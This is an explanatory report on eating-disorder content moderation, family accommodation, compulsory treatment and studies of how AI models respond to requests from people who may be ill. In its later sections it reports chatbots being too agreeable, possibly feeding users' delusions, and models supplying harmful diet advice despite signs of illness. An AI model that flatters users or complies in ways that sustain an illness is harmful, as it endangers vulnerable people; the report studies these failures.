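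The study's recruitment favours its conclusion, because everyone interviewed had lost content and people who were glad to see less of this material had little chance to take part. Feuston and colleagues also call the Reddit ban unjust and say they name the banned forums as a form of activism. Their interviews are good evidence of how moderation can hurt someone, but not of how often it does.

### Why the mistakes are built in

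More careful moderators would still make mistakes like the one about Grace's photograph, because people in recovery and people who promote the illness use many of the same words and pictures. In a Flickr study, Yom-Tov and colleagues found that 36.8% of pro-anorexia users and 6.6% of pro-recovery users tagged photographs as thinspiration. The tag "pro-anorexia" was slightly more common among pro-recovery users (2.4%, against 1.7%), though each figure represents only about five people.

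Yom-Tov and colleagues then tested how well different kinds of connection between users predicted which side someone was on. Similar tags were barely better than guessing (0.52, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). A user's contacts and comments were a better guide (0.74). A moderator who sees a single reported post has the tags and the picture, but not the user's history of contacts and comments.

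A broad filter would also catch more opponents of pro-ana content than supporters. Branley and Covey (2017), in *Pro-ana versus Pro-recovery*, collected public posts containing common eating disorder terms from one day in June 2014 and classified a random sample. Of 356 Tumblr posts, 13.8% were pro-ana, 49.2% opposed pro-ana attitudes and 14% encouraged recovery. On Twitter, the figures were 25.8%, 26.9% and 10.8% of 353 posts. The search terms included ordinary words such as "anorexia", so a filter limited to pro-ana slang would have been more accurate. By June 2014, Tumblr had also had two years to remove pro-ana posts.

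Exempting everything with a recovery label would not solve the problem. *Blurring the Boundaries* (Griffiths, Martyn and colleagues, 2026) examined 250 leading TikTok posts under ten recovery hashtags and found that half contained pro-eating-disorder elements, such as weight comparisons. It also analysed a month of TikTok data from 42 people with a diagnosed eating disorder. About a quarter of the relevant videos carried both recovery and pro-eating-disorder hashtags. People who received more recovery videos also received more pro-eating-disorder ones (Spearman's ρ = 0.91, or 0.81 after allowing for how much TikTok they watched). The study found no link between seeing recovery videos and symptom severity, but 42 people were too few to reveal a small or moderate one.

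The same person may also post both kinds of content at different times. In *Recovery amid pro-anorexia*, Chancellor, Mitra and De Choudhury (2016) studied more than 68 million Tumblr posts and 10,000 users who identified themselves as having anorexia. They used survival analysis, a method for estimating how long an event takes to happen even when some people can no longer be observed before it does. They estimated that only half would show signs of recovery after four years.

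Those signs came from people's posts, not from medical examinations. The estimate also doesn't show whether Tumblr helped or delayed anyone's recovery, which would require comparing users with similar people who didn't use it. But it is a reason not to judge a person by one post, because an account that Tumblr closed in its first year might have become a record of recovery by its fifth.

### What members gain from one another

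Much of the evidence on benefits comes from ANAMIA, a French research project coordinated by the sociologist Antonio Casilli. Its researchers surveyed users of French- and English-language sites in 2011 and 2012 for *Sociability and support in online eating disorder communities*. According to the French research institute i3, users said they joined partly to make up for gaps in health care. Some lived more than an hour's drive from the nearest health facility, and others wanted help with everyday life after leaving hospital. Tubaro concludes in *“Pro” ana?* (2014) that users were asking for extra support rather than rejecting medical ideas of health, and calls the sites an imperfect complement to formal care.

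People in recovery communities report similar benefits. Jones, Blodgett Salafia and Leonard (2022), in *Users’ perceptions of how an unmoderated eating disorder community may benefit or harm their recovery*, surveyed 29 people who used Tumblr's recovery community, 25 of whom had a diagnosis. All but one said it helped their recovery at least a little. One respondent could share feelings there that she struggled to express face to face, and others were encouraged by people further along in recovery. But five said they felt worse about their own recovery after reading posts, and seven said it depended on the day.

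Support can also prolong an illness. Osler and Krueger (2021), in *ProAna Worlds*, argue that other people actively sustain disordered eating in anorexia, and that pro-ana websites do this partly by offering solidarity. Someone who feels understood and under no pressure to change may see less reason to seek treatment. One of the Tumblr users said the community's acceptance made her bulimia seem normal and less serious than it was. Another often felt obliged to help others when she had little strength to spare, which held back her own recovery.

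The evidence that peer support delays treatment is weak, though a review cited by Yom-Tov and colleagues lists discouraging people from seeking help among the risks of pro-ana sites. Few of the pro-ana site users surveyed in 2006 were in treatment, but they may not have wanted it before they found the sites. In the Tumblr recovery community, 21 of the 27 people who answered a question about professional help were receiving it, so peer support and treatment can go together.

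Members' reports are a poor guide to their physical health. Former members of the forum that Reddit banned in 2018 said it helped them feel less alone, and a petition, *reddit staff bring back our eating disorder communities*, credits such forums with many recoveries. Yet Feldhege and colleagues found that users of that forum lost weight on average. Both may be true, because a person can feel less lonely while becoming more ill.

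### The argument that bans create closed communities

Removing pro-ana sites might also make their users harder for doctors and charities to reach. In *Online networks of eating-disorder websites*, Casilli, Pailler and Tubaro (2013) mapped this part of the French web in March 2010 and again in March 2012, using software that follows links between sites. They found 559 sites in 2010 and 593 in 2012, but only 296 appeared in both years. The surviving sites had more links than the others and controlled more of the information that reached their neighbours. Fewer of them connected one cluster of sites to another.

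Casilli and colleagues blame censorship for this change and think it defeats public health campaigns. In 2010 a charity could have asked well-connected sites in the middle of the network to pass on a message. By 2012 almost no sites were left in the middle, and the clusters mostly exchanged material among themselves.

These maps show real websites. For a separate part of the project, Casilli, Rouchier and Tubaro built an agent-based model, a computer program in which many artificial users interact and adjust their attitudes. They based its forum on interviews with internet users who had eating disorders. *Online radicalization is not a fatality*, which announces the results, reports that the artificial users became extreme only under very specific conditions. Their starting attitudes mattered less than how much they took part and how often the membership changed. Casilli and colleagues say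 censorship harms both participation and turnover. A model like this can suggest how a forum might become extreme, but it can't establish that real bans have that effect.

Two maps also can't show that censorship caused the network to split. Blogs often close because their owners lose interest, and the software worked less well on social networks, where some users may have gone. In *Banning pro-ana websites?*, an earlier post about the maps, Casilli called the counts "crude approximations". The second map came only weeks after Tumblr announced its restrictions, too soon to show much of their effect. The closed pro-anorexia groups that Lerman and colleagues found on Twitter formed without strict moderation.

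Casilli and Tubaro also campaigned against the proposed French law to make promoting extreme thinness punishable by prison. Their argument is more convincing against that law than against ordinary moderation, because people have a stronger reason to hide when they risk prison than when they risk losing an account they can usually replace the same day.

### Did removal make anyone more ill?

No one knows how many people were affected. The subscriber count of the forum Reddit closed doesn't show how many people relied on it, and there is no count of recovery posts platforms have removed by mistake.

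The evidence that removal worsened anyone's illness consists of individual accounts. Dani felt depressed after losing her Tumblr friends. A former member of the Reddit forum wrote that they had been trying to recover and now felt like purging. Feuston and colleagues say that moderation led some people to purge, but the post describes only an urge. An urge is still serious in someone with an eating disorder, and sudden isolation quite plausibly set some people back.

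Closing the forum may have helped some members and harmed others, given the weight loss that Feldhege and colleagues recorded. A person who stops posting might belong to either group. In *ed stories*, Baumer and De Choudhury studied more than 12,000 posts from 17 Tumblr blogs and found that pauses in posting often marked a transition in someone's recovery.

### Narrower remedies

Feuston and colleagues propose changes that would reduce these losses without leaving all pro-ana content in place. They want platforms to explain their decisions, archive an account during a dispute instead of deleting it, and return removed posts to the person who wrote them. Returning posts privately is the easiest to defend, because Andrea could have kept her diary without anyone else seeing it. However, someone who had saved thinspiration would get that back too.

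They also favour content warnings that users add themselves. Rose, who was in recovery, said these let her use Twitter safely because she could scroll past posts that might trigger her symptoms. Warnings do little to help someone who is looking for the material.

In BuzzFeed News' *Why Eating Disorders Are So Hard For Instagram And Tumblr To Combat*, Munmun De Choudhury, who worked on the Tumblr recovery study, also recommended that Instagram stop blocking searches for hashtags, show messages with links to help, and put recovery content in people's feeds. She suggested that Tumblr show a message to a user who seems to be writing a pro-anorexia post. The more recent TikTok findings are a reason to be cautious about filling feeds with recovery content, since a video labeled as recovery may not be safe.

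Marie's reaction to the helpline number shows that a link to help can also feel like a dismissal. An AI assistant that declines to write a starvation diet takes away much less than an account ban, which can delete a user's diary and cut them off from friends. But if the assistant gives a helpline number and ends the conversation, the user may conclude, as Marie did, that they are being sent away. *Promoting Connection*, a paper hosted by Facebook, recommends designs that respond to a person's suffering and emotions rather than their eating behaviour.

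*Recovery is Relational* (Choi, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) suggests that people also want help at particular moments in daily life. Its participants, 27 people with eating disorders and 12 friends, relatives and other supporters, attended a design session, kept diaries for two weeks about when they needed support, and discussed in interviews what digital tools might do.

Patients and supporters largely agreed on what kinds of help were needed. But supporters often couldn't see when a patient was feeling an urge, guilt or anxiety, so help came late or didn't fit the moment. Some patients became reluctant to ask again, while supporters felt more responsible and tried harder. Choi and colleagues propose tools that offer support when it is needed and help patients and supporters communicate. For example, a tool might help someone notice that ordinary exercise is becoming compulsive.

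All 27 patients used online communities for recovery, which is unsurprising because the researchers recruited partly through such communities. Four had also used a chatbot. At least ten named no current supporter among their family, partners or friends, so an online community may be their main place to turn between any appointments they have.

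## What happens when clinicians and families say no

Refusing an ill person's request may drive them away, but granting it could help sustain the illness. Families and clinicians faced this choice long before AI companies did. Researchers who followed patients, mostly in observational studies, found little sign that firmness makes people worse in the long run, although many of those patients were not free to leave.

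### Families who go along with the illness

Accommodation occurs when relatives, carers or others adapt their behaviour to a person's symptoms and so help to maintain them. *A Novel Approach to the Involvement of Loved Ones* gives the example of parents who go out of their way to buy the one low-fat yogurt their child will eat, or who let the child eat too little because "at least they are eating something". Parents often do this out of kindness, or to get through dinner without a fight.

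Researchers measure accommodation with a caregiver questionnaire introduced in *Development and validation of the Accommodation and Enabling Scale for Eating Disorders*. Caregivers rate 33 items from 0 (never) to 4 (nearly always) on how often the family changes its routine, reassures the ill person about food and their body, follows their rules for cooking and cleaning, lets them control what everyone eats, and ignores signs of the illness. An assistant that wrote the meal plan in the running example would do something similar by arranging a week of food around the illness's limits.

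*Mother–Father Distress, Accommodation, and Child Eating Disorder Behaviors* (Bédard, Côté and colleagues, 2025) followed 91 couples in Québec whose child, aged 14.5 on average, had anorexia. Both parents filled in a questionnaire when specialist treatment began and reported on their child's behaviour a year later. Parents in more distress accommodated more, and parents who accommodated more reported more eating disorder behaviour a year later, even after the researchers allowed for how ill the child had been at the start.

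Bédard and colleagues also describe earlier work by Salerno and colleagues, who followed patients for 12 months. Patients did worst when both parents accommodated a great deal, better when only one did, and best when neither did. *Family accommodation in eating disorders* (2019), a study of 40 relatives and 18 patients in residential treatment, linked more accommodation to worse symptoms at discharge.

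Two other studies found no such link. *Do parent factors predict early weight gain in family therapy* (Hamadi, Hurlock and colleagues, 2020) covered 55 patients and 89 parents, and accommodation did not predict how the patients' weight changed early in treatment. In *Family-based treatment for transition age youth*, with 39 caregivers and 26 patients aged 16 to 22, changes in accommodation did not predict eating disorder behaviour. Both samples were too small to rule out a modest effect.

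Some of the link may also exist because a very ill child puts more pressure on parents to give in. In Québec, 30.8% of mothers and 42.9% of fathers did not supply the final report on their child. None of these studies randomly assigned families to give in or hold firm. Accommodation probably does prolong some people's illness, but we can't tell from this evidence by how much.

### Parents who take charge of meals

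In family-based treatment, parents stop accommodating the illness. They also decide what the child eats, supervise meals and limit exercise, as *New developments in the diagnosis and treatment of adolescent anorexia nervosa* explains. Once the child's weight is healthier, the parents gradually hand responsibility back and turn to ordinary teenage concerns. The treatment is for adolescents who are medically stable and have not been ill for long.

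*Canadian practice guidelines for the treatment of children and adolescents* reports that across three randomised trials, 43 of 90 patients (47.8%) had a good outcome or full remission with family-based treatment, compared with 26 of 89 (29.2%) in individual therapy. That is about one extra good outcome for every five or six patients. But *Advancements in Family-Based Treatment of Adolescent Anorexia Nervosa* describes one review that found only a small amount of low-quality evidence in favour of family therapy. In another review, of studies up to January 2024, patients in family therapy had better weight outcomes at the end of treatment, but the advantage later shrank.

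These trials are stronger evidence than the accommodation studies because they randomly assigned patients to treatments. However, the therapists providing individual therapy didn't write starvation diets for their patients either, so the trials can't show what happens when someone grants a request for one. They do suggest that parents can overrule a teenager at every meal for months without ruining the chance of recovery.

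Parents can also hold firm in a harmful way. Clinicians call criticism, hostility and emotional over-involvement by carers "expressed emotion", and high levels are associated with poorer outcomes. *Reduction of High Expressed Emotion and Treatment Outcomes in Anorexia Nervosa* found high levels in up to 47% of caregivers. It compared 100 caregivers who took a training course, half in workshops and half online, with 49 who did not. Caregivers in all the groups reported a fall in their expressed emotion, but the patients did not. The size of the reduction partly predicted how much the patients improved.

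### Patients who change their minds in hospital

Many patients enter hospital because a parent, doctor or employer has pressed them to. Guarda, Pinto and colleagues (2007), in *Perceived Coercion and Change in Perceived Need for Admission*, asked 139 patients with eating disorders at Johns Hopkins whether they needed to be there. On admission, 46 (33%) did not agree that they did. When asked again two weeks later, 20 of those 46 (43%) had changed their minds.

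Adults changed their minds more often (17 of 30) than patients under 18 (3 of 16). The patients' sense of having been coerced did not fall, so some apparently came to think the admission was necessary while still feeling forced into it.

The change was probably somewhat smaller than the study found. Another 74 patients answered only one of the two questionnaires, and they had shorter stays, so the study may have missed people who left early because they still disagreed. Some patients may also have thought it wise to agree with the staff while they were in hospital. All the adults were formally voluntary patients, so the result is weak evidence about people whom a court or doctor detains.

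*Patients' Revisions of Their Beliefs About the Need for Hospitalization* avoided the problem of asking people on the ward by interviewing general psychiatric patients again after discharge, when nobody could legally compel them to have treatment. Guarda and colleagues report that 52% of those who had denied needing hospital said in the later interview that they had needed it. *Coercion in psychiatric care* reports that, across studies in general psychiatry, between 33% and 81% of patients later considered their involuntary admission justified or the treatment helpful. It also cites a study in which 51% of committed patients and 38% of voluntary ones said they had been violated as a person during their care.

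### Compulsory treatment

Patients treated under legal compulsion leave hospital in about the same physical state as those who agree to treatment. *Compulsory treatments in eating disorders* (Atti, Mastellari and colleagues, 2020) pooled nine studies of 242 compulsory and 738 voluntary patients. The compulsory patients had a slightly lower body mass index (weight adjusted for height) on admission, by 0.57 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.91), but the difference was not significant at discharge. They stayed three weeks longer on average. In four of the six studies that reported discharge figures, the patients were still underweight when they left.

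The evidence on deaths is harder to interpret. *Compulsory treatment in anorexia nervosa* (Ramsay, Ward and colleagues, 1999) compared compulsory and voluntary patients at the Maudsley Hospital in London, and more of the compulsory patients died in the five years after admission. *Follow-up mortality study of compulsorily treated patients with anorexia nervosa* (2015) traced 81 patients from each group for about two decades. By then 27 of the 162 had died, and the groups' death rates no longer differed significantly.

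Compulsion may not have caused the early difference. In the figures that Atti and colleagues collected, 59.3% of the compulsory patients had harmed themselves, compared with 33.3% of the others, and the compulsory patients had been in hospital an average of 3.3 times before, compared with 1.8. Atti and colleagues' finding of no difference in mortality across three combined studies is unreliable, because they list the same death rate, 12.3%, for both Maudsley groups. That contradicts what the hospital's own researchers reported.

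The French study *Longitudinal investigation of patients receiving involuntary treatment for extremely severe anorexia nervosa* (Di Lodovico, 2024) compared 23 involuntary patients with 25 voluntary ones and followed them for almost four years after discharge. The voluntary patients did better at restoring their weight (p = 0.01), but the groups did not differ significantly in BMI, quality of life or deaths. The involuntary patients described bad experiences, yet they were more likely than at admission to think the treatment had been necessary (p < 0.01), and by the end their views were similar to the voluntary group's. With only 48 patients, the study could have missed a substantial difference in deaths.

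There is less evidence about younger patients. *Involuntary Treatment for Child and Adolescent Anorexia Nervosa* cites a study in which adolescents treated involuntarily did better in the long term, but it compared only 16 of them with 34 voluntary patients. Involuntary treatment more often involves tube feeding and takes longer, so young people spend more time away from their friends and families.

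All these studies compare patients who were forced into treatment with patients who accepted it. None includes patients who refused treatment and did not receive it. The studies show that forced patients often do about as well as willing ones, but they can't show how many would have died or recovered without treatment.

Patients' accounts partly explain the contrast between bad memories and later approval. Tan, Stewart and colleagues (2010), in *Attitudes of patients with anorexia nervosa to compulsory treatment and coercion*, interviewed 29 young women in southern England, aged 15 to 26. Only two had been under a formal treatment order, but 15 described losing their freedom to choose, for instance because someone threatened them with detention. All 29 thought compulsion was right when necessary to save a life. Most opposed formal compulsion in other cases because they thought recovery required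 some cooperation from the patient.

These women cared most about how their parents and clinicians treated them. Those who resented the restrictions said they had felt dismissed, belittled or punished. Others saw strict supervision as care because they trusted the people responsible for it. One wanted staff to ask patients why they were resisting, and "not to assume you know". *How young people perceive change to occur in family therapy* reports the same emphasis on trust. But nearly all the women Tan and colleagues interviewed were still in treatment, so the interviews largely missed people who had left in anger.

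Forced treatment can leave lasting damage. In *Living and leaving a life of coercion*, Mac Donald, Gustafsson and colleagues (2023) interviewed seven Danish women who had each experienced between five and more than 100 episodes of involuntary treatment. The women compared it to assault or punishment, and most described after-effects close to symptoms of trauma, such as dreaming about it or fearing touch. Even so, they generally came to think at least some of it had been necessary. Some said it had spared them an argument with the illness, because they felt allowed to eat only when they had no choice. In *Severe and Enduring Eating Disorders*, a 37-year-old woman was grateful that treatment had improved her physical state, but said it "didn’t take away the illness one bit".

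Compulsion fails for some patients. In *More pressure, more release?*, Stone, Albert and colleagues (2026) describe a Dutch team that stopped forcing certain young people to eat after months of struggle had made matters worse. Before stopping, the team sought a second opinion and the agreement of the patients and their parents, and made an emergency plan with a paediatrician. The patients then decided what to eat, and the team kept treating them. Stone and colleagues acknowledge that this approach carries a high risk of death.

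They interviewed two former patients. One had needed trauma treatment after forced feeding, and for a time even fastening a seat belt caused her stress. The other said that each time she avoided food by resisting, she wanted to resist more. She later took control of her own nutrition and went home, where two clinicians supported the family with at least two visits a week for four months. The sample is very small, and most of the researchers had worked on the treatment team, which they say may have biased them in favour of the new policy. Their account still gives good reason to doubt that more pressure always helps. But the team only stopped compelling patients; it did not write them a diet designed to keep them underweight.

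### Trust and dropping out

Outpatients are more like people using an assistant, because they can leave. *Finding modifiable predictors of treatment dropout* (Pannekoek, Byrne and Fursland, 2015) reports that almost 40% of 332 people who had individual therapy at a public eating disorder service dropped out.

Researchers have looked for an explanation in the therapeutic alliance, which is the strength of the bond between patient and therapist and how far they agree on the goals and tasks of treatment, but the results conflict. *Therapeutic alliance and symptom change in enhanced cognitive-behavioural therapy for eating disorders* (Raykos, McEvoy and colleagues, 2013), a study of 200 patients in Australia, found that the alliance was unrelated to dropping out or to improvement in symptoms.

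*The Relationship Between Therapeutic Alliance, Early Symptom Change, and Outcome* (Werz, Tuschen‐Caffier and Voderholzer, 2025) found small effects of alliance among 173 inpatients with anorexia at a German clinic. Of these patients, 54 left against advice and the team discharged another four for not following the treatment. Each standard deviation of better alliance in the ninth week was associated with about 1.5 times the odds of completing treatment. Alliance in the second week explained only 2.6% of the variation in early weight gain, and the part of the alliance that mattered was agreement about what the patient would have to do.

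Early improvement in symptoms predicted overall improvement much better, explaining 19.0% of the variation, though partly because the overall change includes the early change. Patients who improved early also had a better alliance with their therapists in the ninth week. Werz and colleagues conclude that therapists need not fear being clear and directive about eating. That is encouraging, but the study did not compare directive therapists with gentler ones, and its patients had all sought treatment.

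Therapists have a reason to explain a refusal, because patients can hardly agree on the tasks of treatment if nobody has explained the plan. Trust may matter even more when the stakes are highest. In *The importance of individualised care, good communication and trust*, a paper on tube feeding under restraint, patients and families said that trust was critical to a person's ability to act against the eating disorder.

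### Reassurance, cosmetic surgery and delusions

The accommodation questionnaire grew out of research on families of people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Suppose a man fears that he hit a pedestrian on the drive home and asks his wife whether she heard a bump. She says no, and his anxiety eases for a few minutes, but then the doubt returns and he asks again. Each answer strengthens the habit of asking.

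The standard psychological treatment, exposure and response prevention, helps people face the doubt without performing the compulsion. With a therapist's help, the man and his wife might agree in advance that she will stop answering. She could then tell him she can see he is frightened and offer to sit with him. This kind of agreement is harder to reach with someone whose anorexia is ego-syntonic, because they may never accept that a refusal is in their interest.

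A chatbot can undo this arrangement. It is available at three in the morning, and the man can reword the question 20 times and get 20 answers. Every answer may be accurate and sensible, so a company that checked replies one at a time would miss the harm, which comes from the repetition. An assistant could point out that the man has asked several times and suggest the response he practised in therapy, but only if it has access to the earlier questions.

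People with body dysmorphic disorder are preoccupied with a flaw in their appearance that others barely notice. Many seek cosmetic procedures, which rarely relieve the disorder. The person may dislike the result, or like it and begin to worry about another feature. Surgeons are therefore advised to screen for the disorder, decline to operate and refer the patient for psychological treatment, though a patient who is turned away can find another surgeon. Much of the evidence on how these procedures turn out comes from psychiatric patients looking back on them, which leaves out people who were satisfied and never sought psychiatric help.

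Delusions raise a similar problem. A man who believes his neighbours are spying on him might ask a chatbot to find the pattern in a list of their comings and goings. If the chatbot finds one, it has accepted the belief behind the request. Clinicians usually respond to the fear, without endorsing the delusion or arguing about it. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT because it had made the chatbot too agreeable, and journalists and psychiatrists have since described people whose delusions grew during long conversations with chatbots. These cases can't establish that chatbots caused the illness, because people who are becoming psychotic may also start using chatbots more.

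### What an assistant cannot provide

The refusals that seem to help come from someone who stays, gives a reason and offers another kind of help. A parent who insists that a child eat dinner is still there at breakfast, and a surgeon who declines to operate can explain the decision and arrange a referral. Even the Dutch team that stopped compelling its patients to eat kept treating them.

An assistant that refuses a request can give a reason and offer other help, but it can't stay involved as a clinician can. A clinician has a duty of care, can examine the patient and order blood tests, and can phone after a missed appointment. An assistant has no such duty and sees only what the user chooses to share. If the user closes the conversation after a refusal, the assistant normally can't find out whether they ate that evening or fainted the next day.

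This makes the evidence from hospitals only a partial guide. An assistant that declines to write a diet does not restrain anyone, so it is very unlikely to cause the kind of trauma the Danish women described. But the patients who changed their minds at Johns Hopkins had spent two weeks eating regular meals among staff and other patients. A user may read one reply and leave, so the assistant has more reason than a clinician to connect the user with someone who can follow up, for example by offering to draft a message to a doctor or relative before the user leaves.

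## Can an assistant recognise illness in a request?

The parents and clinicians in those studies already knew the person was ill, but an assistant often has only a few lines of text. AI models identify eating disorders well from a full description of the symptoms. Their replies are much less safe when the signs are scattered through an ordinary question about food, and some models reply less cautiously to people who don't fit the stereotype of an eating disorder patient.

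### Disclosure, wording and parameters

An assistant can look for signs of illness in a user's disclosures, wording and parameters. A disclosure is a user's statement that they have, or have had, an eating disorder. The wording may contain implicit cues, such as guilt after a normal meal, fear of eating with other people or slang from pro-ana communities. A parameter is a detail the user specifies, such as a food limit.

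Disclosures are the clearest evidence but are often missing. People who see their symptoms as consistent with their own values and goals may not think they have anything to disclose. Most of the pro-ana site users surveyed in 2006 had never been formally diagnosed, and some people who have a diagnosis keep it private. A disclosure can also be out of date, since someone who had anorexia at 16 may be well at 35.

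Implicit cues are more common, but each one is weak, since plenty of healthy people feel guilty about dessert. The cues become informative in bulk. *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care* (Linardon, 2026) describes a study in which Chu and colleagues collected 2.6 million tweets, trained versions of an AI model to write like different online communities, and gave each version a screening questionnaire for eating disorders. The version that imitated the pro-eating-disorder community scored considerably higher than the others. The study compared whole communities, but an assistant may have to judge one person from one sentence.

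Leading chatbots often missed subtle cues when clinicians tested them. In May 2026 mpathic, a Seattle company that tests AI models, published results from conversations that licensed clinicians had designed and scored. According to GeekWire, the models did worse on eating disorders than on the other two subjects, suicide risk and misinformation, partly because people often present the risk as dieting, discipline or improving their health. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best overall and was the least likely to respond harmfully. Gemini 2.5 Flash handled high-risk scenarios better than subtle ones. GPT-5.2 was often supportive but was also the most likely to give harmful information.

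Newer models have since replaced all three. mpathic also has a commercial interest in the subject and acknowledges in *New AI Benchmarking Reveals Leading AI Chatbots* (2026) that it works with several laboratories whose models it may have tested. But its use of long conversations is valuable, because a person may reveal an illness gradually. Danielle Schlosser, a co-founder of mpathic, said in Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) that the quality of advice tends to fall as a conversation goes on.

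### The same question from different people

In *Safer for Whom?*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested how models respond to real questions and how the replies change with information about the user. They took posts from an online eating disorder forum, which they describe in one place as a support forum and in another as a pro-anorexia community. They used an AI model to pick out posts that asked for help, selected 100 at random, and removed those of fewer than ten words, which left 97. The posts often contained the community's slang, and some gave the writer's height or weight.

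The researchers sent each question to three open-weight models (Gemma 4, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.6), which anyone can download and run. They sent it once by itself and once with each of 16 short user profiles, which made 1,649 prompts per model. Each profile gave two of three facts about the user: race (White, Black or Asian), gender (female or male) and body mass index (low or high). About 70% also disclosed an eating disorder, for example by saying the user was relapsing. Profiles also included ordinary details, such as a pet or a favourite game.

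Claude then graded every reply on the seven categories of risk that Winecoff and Klyman had drawn up. A reply earned two points in a category if its risk was low, one if it was medium and none if it was high. With $s_k$ as the points in category $k$, the score was:

$$\text{Safety score} = \frac{s_1 + s_2 + \cdots + s_7}{7 \times 2}$$

A reply with low risk in five categories, medium in one and high in one would get 11 of the 14 possible points, or 79%. A reply can therefore score fairly high even if it contains one seriously harmful piece of advice. Under the grading rules, a disclaimer could not offset such advice. The researchers excluded outright refusals from the score, but these were only 0.04% of replies.

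With a profile, GLM averaged 82.8%, Gemma 79.5% and Qwen 67.7%. Without one, scores were six to eight points lower, and high-risk replies were about twice as common. The models did worst on general diet advice and on not encouraging disordered behaviours, the two categories that matter most for a meal plan. They did best at not helping users hide symptoms, perhaps because that harm is easier to recognise.

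A disclosure raised the average score by 10 to 14 points. Profiles as a whole added only 6 to 8 points, and most contained a disclosure, so profiles without one can't have added much and may have lowered the score. Disclosure improved scores in six of the seven categories. The exception was narrow views about eating disorders, where the models became more cautious about diet advice but often failed to correct a user's mistaken idea of who can be ill.

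Body size made the largest difference of any personal characteristic. Replies to users with a low body mass index scored higher than replies to users with a high one, by about 15 points in Gemma and GLM and 25 points in Qwen. Women received safer replies than men, and White users received safer replies than Black or Asian users, but these gaps were generally below five points. All these differences were statistically significant (p < .001, except for gender in GLM, where p = .002), but the difference between Black and Asian users was not.

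### Problems with the comparison

Bias probably doesn't explain all of the body-size gap. Each profile that mentioned body mass index gave both a current figure and a goal. In the low profiles, both figures were below the healthy range, and the goal would have been dangerous for anyone. In the high profiles, the goal was lower than the current figure but never in the underweight range. A model that became more cautious after reading a dangerous goal was responding to a real difference. To separate the two effects, a study would need to vary current size while holding the danger of the goal constant.

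Bias may still explain much of the gap. The questions came from an eating disorder forum, and most of the profiles disclosed an illness, whatever the user's size. A user with a high body mass index who says they are relapsing also needs a careful reply.

The grading is also open to some doubt. One clinician with expertise in eating disorders rated 90 replies, producing 628 usable ratings. Claude gave the same rating in 74% of cases, a lower-risk rating in 18% and a higher-risk one in 7%, so the replies may have been less safe than their scores suggest. The weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance and gives larger disagreements more weight, was 0.77 overall, where 1 is perfect, but only 0.54 for narrow views about eating disorders.

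The clinician rated only replies to questions without profiles, so nobody checked whether Claude graded fairly when it was given the user's size, gender and race. The true gap would be wider than reported if Claude graded diet advice more leniently for larger users, and narrower if it graded more strictly.

A model with a low score may have detected the signs of illness and complied anyway. The models gave single answers of up to 150 words, so they had no chance to respond to more information. Wang and colleagues didn't test the leading commercial assistants, whose developers may add their own instructions about eating disorders. Their results are good evidence that capable models can miss illness in real questions or comply despite it, but don't give a failure rate for ChatGPT or Claude.

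### Why a case description is easier

Models do much better with a case description, a short account of a patient that researchers write to test diagnosis. In *Benchmarking Generative Artificial Intelligence Against Human Judgment in Eating Disorder Case Recognition*, Linardon and Messer (2026) gave ChatGPT-5.4 a description of someone with a restrictive eating disorder whose weight was low, average or higher. They asked what the problem was and what care the person needed, and repeated the prompts 20 times. They compared the answers with clinicians' answers from earlier research.

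| Weight in the description | ChatGPT: identified a definite or possible eating disorder | Clinicians: identified one | ChatGPT: recommended specialist treatment | Clinicians: recommended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 100% | 47% | 100% | 35% |
| Average | 100% | 21% | 100% | 19% |
| Higher | 90% | 16% | 100% | 17% |

ChatGPT also recognised binge eating disorder in a second description every time, compared with 59% of people in a community sample. It recommended evidence-based treatment 100% of the time, compared with 50% for the sample. Gemini 3 and Claude 4.5 gave similar results.

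These figures are impressive, but 20 answers about one case measure ChatGPT's consistency, not its accuracy across different patients. Both descriptions were of ill people, so a model that diagnosed an eating disorder in everyone would have done just as well. Linardon cautions in his review that nobody yet knows how such models would perform in real clinical encounters.

The writer of a case description has already decided which facts matter, gathered them into a paragraph and left out most of the rest. The researcher then asks what is wrong, which directs the model to look for an illness. The user in the running example asks only for menus, and doesn't mention fearing weight gain or skipping dinner with friends. The model has to notice a possible illness while writing the menus. Schlosser told Axios that models trained to be helpful tend to agree with the user.

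A model could therefore diagnose anorexia correctly from a description and still write a starvation diet for someone who has it. The two studies used different models, so they can't show how often one model does both. A company could find out by giving its model case descriptions and then casual requests from the same imaginary patients.

McCalla, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*, gave ten models 1,152 invented descriptions and asked for a single diagnosis. The models named anorexia almost every time when the symptoms were explicit (mean 100%, SD 0.1%), but the rate fell to 23.6% (SD 10.1%) when the symptoms were ambiguous.

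Many of those answers were not mistakes, because the researchers wrote the ambiguous descriptions to allow other diagnoses. In one, the patient denied being preoccupied with food or weight. The models were also older, and included GPT-3.5. But the drop illustrates how much high scores in such tests depend on clear information, which a casual request rarely contains.

### Body size, gender and race

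The ambiguous descriptions also revealed biases. McCalla and colleagues kept the symptoms identical and changed only facts such as the patient's race, gender and income. The models diagnosed anorexia in 25.4% of cases when the patient was White, compared with:

- 46.4% when the patient was Asian (odds ratio 2.88, 95% confidence interval 2.44 to 3.42)
- 15.6% when the patient was Black (0.51, 0.42 to 0.62)
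- 7.4% when the patient was Latino or Latina (0.20, 0.16 to 0.26)

The models gave the diagnosis to poorer patients less often than to richer ones (20.1% against 27.2%; odds ratio 0.61, 0.53 to 0.70). They named anorexia in only 7 of 720 cases for Latino men.

Overall, the ten models gave the diagnosis to women less often than to men (17.5% against 29.8%; odds ratio 0.43, 0.37 to 0.49), though two showed the opposite pattern. The stereotype of a thin, White, female patient would predict more diagnoses among women. The result also contrasts with that of Wang and colleagues, who found that the models they tested gave women safer replies. McCalla's team suggests that developers may have overcorrected for gender stereotypes in training, but did not test this explanation.

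An earlier study, *Exploring Biases of Large Language Models in the Field of Mental Health* (Schnepper, Roemmel and colleagues, 2025), found little sign of gender bias in how GPT-4 judged symptoms. The researchers took 30 published cases of anorexia or bulimia and changed the gender of the patient and the patient's partner. GPT-4 gave male and female patients almost the same score for eating disorder symptoms (5.65 and 5.61; 95% confidence interval for the difference -0.10 to 0.14; P = .88). But it rated men's mental quality of life lower than women's (12.8 against 15.1; 95% confidence interval -6.15 to -0.35; P = .04), although the researchers knew of no real-world evidence for such a difference.

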